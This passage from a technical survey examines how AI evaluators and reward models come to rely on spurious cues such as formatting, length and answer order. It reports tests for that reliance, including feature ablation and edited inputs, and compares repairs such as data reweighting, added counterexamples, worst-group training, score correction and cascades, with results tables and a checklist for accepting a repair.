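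Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used this method to find formatting features in six fine-tuned reward models. They compared activations on 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) and one without. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, including one that responds to the asterisks that mark bold type. They then set these features to zero and tested the models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

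| Test pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the better formatting | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Both answers have the same formatting | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Incorrect answer has the better formatting | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Accuracy fell where formatting had helped and rose where it had misled, as expected if the models relied on formatting. But the gap between the first and last rows shrank only from 42 to 29 points. About 70% of the effect remained, so other features must account for most of it.

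Some of those features may be in layers that the method could not cover. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the original Llama model, and these reconstructed the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had changed the later layers more. If so, autoencoders trained on the base model work worst in the layers where fine-tuning is most likely to have created a new reliance on a cue.

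Features are also easy to mislabel. Nagilla (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found features that separated good from bad solutions largely by whether the solution was complete, though they seemed to reflect reasoning quality. Length, a finished reasoning section and a boxed final answer alone distinguished good from bad solutions with an AUC of 0.70.

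### From a suspicion to a test

An evaluator's stated reasons, attributions, attention maps and probes can only suggest that it relies on a cue. They cannot rule one out. Its confidence does not point to any particular cue. Switching off an internal feature gives stronger evidence because it shows that the feature affects verdicts, but the developer still needs edited texts to establish what the feature represents. *BiasReducer* (2026), which looks for length, confidence and flattery inside reward models, uses lengthened and shortened answers to determine which internal direction represents greater length. To confirm that the cue itself changes verdicts, the developer needs to change it in the text and compare the effect with that of a control edit.

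Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, combine attention scores with tests on edited reviews. They use attention to list the words that matter most to a classifier of product and film reviews, then keep those that matter in one dataset but not in another. This list still includes legitimate words such as "delicious", which is informative about restaurants but not about films. They therefore replace each word with synonyms and check whether accuracy falls. In one negative review, changing "bread" to "loaf" made the model classify it as positive. This test needs no new labels, because the edited reviews keep their original ones.

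## Reducing reliance on a cue and checking the repair

A repair is worth trying only if the evaluator uses the cue. To check whether PaperScorer relied on the order of a paper's parts, Konan and colleagues reversed the pages or sections. The image model's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.1% and the text model's from 67.0% to 64.9%, though the reversed tests used only about half of the papers. These losses are small, so there is little to repair. If an edit reveals heavy reliance on a cue, the developer can try the following repairs, starting with the one that takes the least work.

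### Removing the cue from the input

A developer can prevent an evaluator from using a cue by removing it from both the training papers and the new ones. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier worked example uses both quality and formatting, and the developer strips the formatting only from new papers. The evaluator then treats the cue as absent from every new paper. It gives even those with a good quality signal a 21% chance of acceptance, so it rejects every new paper.

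PaperScorer gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost when a cue is removed. Its text version, which receives no page layout, is only 2 to 3 points less accurate than its image version, and part of that gap probably comes from the missing figures.

For chatbot answers, the developer can convert both to plain text. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how often prompted evaluators prefer Markdown formatting when the content is the same. On 30 pairs, four of the five evaluators preferred the formatted answer 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators did so 57% of the time on average. If people care this little about formatting, removing it should lose little information about quality.

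Removing a cue usually fails because something correlated with it remains. The masked ICLR 2024 papers still had gaps where the author names had been, and a paper's length is still visible in plain text.

### Balancing the training data

The developer can also keep the cue in the input but make it useless for predicting the label. In the worked example, 90 of 100 accepted papers have the cue and 90 of 100 rejected papers lack it. Keeping ten papers for each combination of decision and cue removes the association, but it leaves only 40 of the 200 papers. Weighting the papers wastes less data. Each paper gets the weight

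w = P(label) × P(cue) / P(label and cue),

where "cue" stands for the paper's own cue value, present or absent. Papers that follow the cue get a weight of 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56, and papers that contradict it get 0.25 / 0.05 = 5. The weighted set is about as informative as 72 equally weighted papers, by the usual formula (Σw)² / Σw². The stronger the cue, the more data either method costs.

When balancing fails, it is usually because it also removes legitimate information. This may partly explain why the reward model trained on length-balanced WebGPT answers was only slightly better than chance.

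A related approach drops close decisions, whose labels are the noisiest, to strengthen the quality signal. Konan and colleagues kept only accepted papers in the top 40% of their year's ratings and rejected papers in the bottom 40%. With training data up to 2025, this raised accuracy on 2025 papers by 1.6 points for the image model and 0.3 for the text model, but lowered it on 2026 papers by 0.9 and 1.7. Once the training data included 2026, accuracy fell in three of the four comparisons. The filter also shrinks the training set. It may strengthen cues such as polish and length too, if papers with extreme ratings differ more in these as well as in quality.

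### Adding counterexamples

When too few training examples contradict the cue, the developer can create more. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for twelve cues, including length, formatting, a confident tone and the order of the answers. They started from pairs of a better and a worse answer. For most of the cues, they used GPT-4o to write new bad answers that looked plausible, contained subtle errors and displayed the cue prominently, and then to check that the original good answer was still better. For cues outside the answers, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one answer, they changed the prompt instead.

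They trained two kinds of evaluator on this data. The first gives each answer a score s, and its loss is

loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ))],

where s⁺ is the score of the good answer, s⁻ that of the original bad answer and sᵢ those of the added bad answers. The constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. The loss falls only if the good answer scores higher than all the others, including those with the cue. The second kind of evaluator writes out its reasoning and verdict. It first learned from a small number of GPT-4o's explanations and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct verdicts.

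The test used human-labelled pairs with an added cue that favoured the wrong answer. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Overturned" is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong once the cue was added.

| Evaluator and training | Overturned | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, misleading cue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: ordinary training | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Scores: OffsetBias counterexamples | 29.6% | 77.4% | 60.9% |
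| Scores: new counterexamples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Written verdicts: no training | 26.9% | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| Written verdicts: reinforcement learning, no counterexamples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Written verdicts: supervised, OffsetBias counterexamples | 20.5% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Written verdicts: reinforcement learning, new counterexamples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

OffsetBias, an earlier method, adds flawed but attractive answers without targeting each cue separately. The new counterexamples worked much better, bringing the share of overturned verdicts close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.2%), the most robust prompted evaluator in the study. For the scoring evaluators, part of the gain may come from the new loss, since the other two versions used a different one.

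The last column suggests that the repair overcorrected. After training on the new counterexamples, both evaluators were more accurate with the misleading cue than without it. The figures imply that adding the cue corrected roughly 58% of the scoring evaluator's wrong verdicts, compared with 24% after ordinary training. The cue always favoured the bad answer in the new training examples, so the evaluator could learn that the cue signals a bad answer. The rewriting may also have made some bad answers easier to spot. Testing pairs in which the better answer has the cue would distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark has no such pairs.

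Adding too many counterexamples can reduce an evaluator's agreement with human preferences. With one counterexample for every four original pairs, the evaluator that writes verdicts agreed with human preferences on 60.7% of RMB, a general benchmark. With equal numbers of each, agreement fell to 53.2%, and the share of overturned verdicts was no lower (11.9%). A developer should therefore start with a small share of counterexamples and include examples in which the better answer has the cue.

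### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it tolerates large errors on a small group of papers. The developer can instead divide the papers into groups by label and cue and minimize the loss of the worst-served group:

minimize over the weights θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

In the worked example, an evaluator that uses both quality and the cue has an average loss of 0.29, compared with 0.61 for one that uses only quality, so ordinary training selects the first. But on the papers that contradict the cue, the first evaluator's loss is 2.03, while the second's is still 0.61. Minimizing the worst group's loss therefore selects the evaluator that uses only quality. This lowers accuracy on papers like those in the training set from 90% to 70%.

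This method needs a cue label for every training paper and enough papers in the smallest group. If only 30 of 10,000 papers contradict the cue, a large model can memorize them. The worst-group training loss is then low even though the model still follows the cue on new papers.

VERA uses a related method, described earlier, that gives extra weight to errors in verdicts that seem unreliable and needs no group labels. The method helped on misleading pairs but made the smaller model much worse on safety-related prompts.

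For reward models, the developer can try to separate length from quality. The model produces two scores, s_quality and s_length, and learns preferences from their sum:

loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻) + λ |corr(s_quality, length)|, with s = s_quality + s_length.

Here σ converts the difference in scores into a probability, and the second term penalizes any correlation between the quality score and length. After training, the developer discards s_length. But longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, and the penalty makes the quality score less likely to reflect this. Two other length corrections failed this way in the experiment by Bu and colleagues mentioned earlier.

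### Correcting scores afterwards

If retraining is too expensive, the developer can subtract the estimated effect of the cue from the score. For length, the corrected log-odds are

s′ = s − β (ln length − average ln length).

The developer should estimate β by padding papers, because a correction based on a regression across different papers would also remove the effect of the extra content in longer papers. If doubling a paper's length with padding raises its log-odds by 0.14, β is 0.14 / ln 2 = 0.20. The correction then subtracts 0.08 from the log-odds of a paper 1.5 times the typical length.

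This correction assumes that length has the same effect on every paper, and it has to be estimated separately for each evaluator. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 strongly preferred padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Subtraction also can't supply a judgement that the evaluator never learned. In the worked example, an evaluator that used both signals would recover the 70% accuracy of the quality signal, but one that used only the cue would have no signal left.

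A second model can also check an evaluator's verdicts. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues trained a checker that reads a verdict, explains whether a cue may have caused it and, if so, prompts the evaluator to judge again. Their 8-billion-parameter checker raised the accuracy of eight prompted evaluators by an average of 18.5 points on pairs with a misleading cue. The gains were largest when the cue was length, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 20.2% to 92.0%.

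Some of this gain may not come from removing bias. In the length test, the correct answer was always a bare number of about two tokens and the wrong one a worked solution of about 139, so always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 100%. With the checker, Llama-3.1-8B was right on 92.0% of these pairs, but only 44.0% were pairs it had also judged correctly when the two answers had similar lengths. So the checker did more than restore correct verdicts that the length difference had changed. It may have helped solve the problems, or steered the evaluator towards short answers.

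Yang and colleagues tested for such a shortcut with a new set in which the longer answer was always correct. A checker trained only on yes-or-no labels had done well on the original test but scored 0% on the new set, so it had learned a new length rule in place of the old one. The checker trained on written explanations remained accurate.

Soumik compared nine ways of correcting prompted evaluators without training. The most successful method used a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, judged each pair in both orders, and declared a tie if the verdicts differed. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not significant. The paper is inconsistent about how many gains remain significant after correction for multiple tests, giving three in one place and two in another.

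Higher agreement doesn't show that the evaluators relied less on cues. The order of the answers had almost no effect even before the correction. Some of the gain may come from declaring more ties, since the human labels also include ties.

### Does reinforcement learning cure the problem?

Shahhosseini and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches evaluators to imitate reviewers, including their biases, while reinforcement learning teaches them to reason about the criteria and so to generalize. They also warn that a badly designed reward can mislead an evaluator. One of their main examples is Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, who first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reviews and then continued with reinforcement learning. Half of the reward came from another language model that compared the generated review with a reference. The other half depended on the format and on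 how close the predicted rating ŝ was to the human average s:

rating reward = exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows.

On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, the mean squared error of the ratings fell from 2.83 to 2.59, and their rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.63. The large improvement in ranking may not all come from reinforcement learning, because the supervised stage used only ICLR 2024 papers, while the second stage used almost 18,000 papers from several conferences and years. A fair comparison would also train the supervised model on the additional papers.

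Zeng and colleagues did not edit any cues, so their results don't show whether the evaluator relied on them less. The survey reports better results for ReviewRL across venues such as NeurIPS and ICLR, but ReviewRL's test set contains only ICLR papers.

PaperScorer's results point the other way. Konan and colleagues trained the same base models on ICLR papers with each method.

| Model and training | ICLR accuracy | ICLR AUC | ICLR papers accepted | arXiv accuracy | arXiv AUC |
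|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, supervised | 68.3% | 0.736 | 51% | 64.2% | 0.719 |
| Images, reinforcement learning | 55.0% | 0.517 | 73% | 60.3% | 0.557 |
| Text, supervised | 66.0% | 0.721 | 47% | 59.5% | 0.723 |
| Text, reinforcement learning | 56.1% | 0.517 | 93% | 58.5% | 0.596 |

The reinforcement-learned models could barely rank ICLR papers, with an AUC of 0.517, probably because they had a poor starting point. Konan and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, and their base models accepted nearly every paper. Zeng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without that stage made their model rate most papers around 6. The algorithm is a less likely reason, because the one used for PaperScorer also worked in ReviewRL after a supervised stage. PaperScorer's failure therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning always does worse than supervised training.

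Comparing accuracy doesn't show which method is more robust. From ICLR to arXiv, the supervised text model lost 6.5 points, while the one trained with reinforcement learning gained 2.4. That gain isn't evidence of robustness, because the second model had learned too little to lose much. High accuracy on familiar papers isn't evidence of it either, because a model that relies on a cue can score higher on them than one that judges quality.

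The worked example also gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning would remove a cue by itself. If the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, following the cue gives an average reward of 0.90 and following quality gives 0.70. Using quality in addition to the cue doesn't increase the reward, whereas it slightly lowers the supervised loss.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they edited cues. Reinforcement learning without counterexamples reduced the share of overturned verdicts from 26.9% to 20.7%, and adding counterexamples reduced it to 10.8%. For the scoring evaluator, the share was 12.2% with counterexamples and no reinforcement learning. The choice of training examples thus seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods. A complete test would also train the verdict-writing evaluator on the same counterexamples with supervised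 learning alone, which Zhou and colleagues did not do.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger evaluator

Another option, used by CascadedEval, is to let the fine-tuned evaluator decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger, more expensive one. This can save money and correct some errors, but it misses errors that the first evaluator makes with high confidence, and a spurious cue can produce many of these.

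In the worked example, an evaluator that uses both signals is 95% confident when they agree and 79% confident when they conflict. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%, it judges only the cases where the signals agree. The table shows what happens to those cases when the cue changes.

| Cue on new papers | Share of cases kept | Confidence | Accuracy of kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
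| As in training | 66% | 95% | 95% |
| Random | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Reversed | 34% | 95% | 21% |

Even if the stronger evaluator made no mistakes, 15% of all verdicts would be wrong with the random cue and 27% with the reversed one. The developer can detect these errors by also sending a random sample of confident cases to the stronger evaluator or to human reviewers.

The second evaluator also has to be more accurate than the first on the cases it receives. PaperScorer, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all performed close to chance on ICLR papers with middling ratings, so passing such papers from one to another would help little.

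Konan and colleagues combined evaluators differently. They gave PaperScorer's acceptance probability to a Claude-based reviewing agent, whose accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. However, any cue that influences PaperScorer's score may then influence the agent too.

### Deciding whether to accept the repair

Before retraining, the developer should set aside test papers and decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose. The repaired evaluator then goes through the following checks:

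1. Repeat the cue edits and their controls on the old and new evaluators. Put the cue on good items as well as bad ones, to find out whether the new evaluator now penalizes it.
2. Repeat the tests on other venues, later years and misleading pairs. Report AUC and the accuracy where the cue is right and where it is wrong.
3. Look for a substitute cue by fitting a simple model that predicts each evaluator's scores from countable features. If the weight on length falls but the weight on the number of references rises, edit the references next.
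4. Train the repaired evaluator at least twice, because reliance on a cue can vary between training runs, as it did for the evaluators of agent logs.
5. Report the accuracy given up on ordinary cases next to the accuracy gained on misleading ones.

The last two numbers determine how common misleading cases must be for the repair to be worthwhile. If accuracy falls by L points on ordinary cases and rises by G on misleading ones, the repair improves overall accuracy when misleading cases make up more than L / (L + G) of the total. Zhou and colleagues' scoring evaluator lost 1.5 points on the original pairs and gained 23.6 on those with a misleading cue, so the repair improves its overall accuracy if more than about 6% of future pairs are misleading. The true threshold could be higher, because this estimate leaves out any loss on pairs in which the better answer has the cue.
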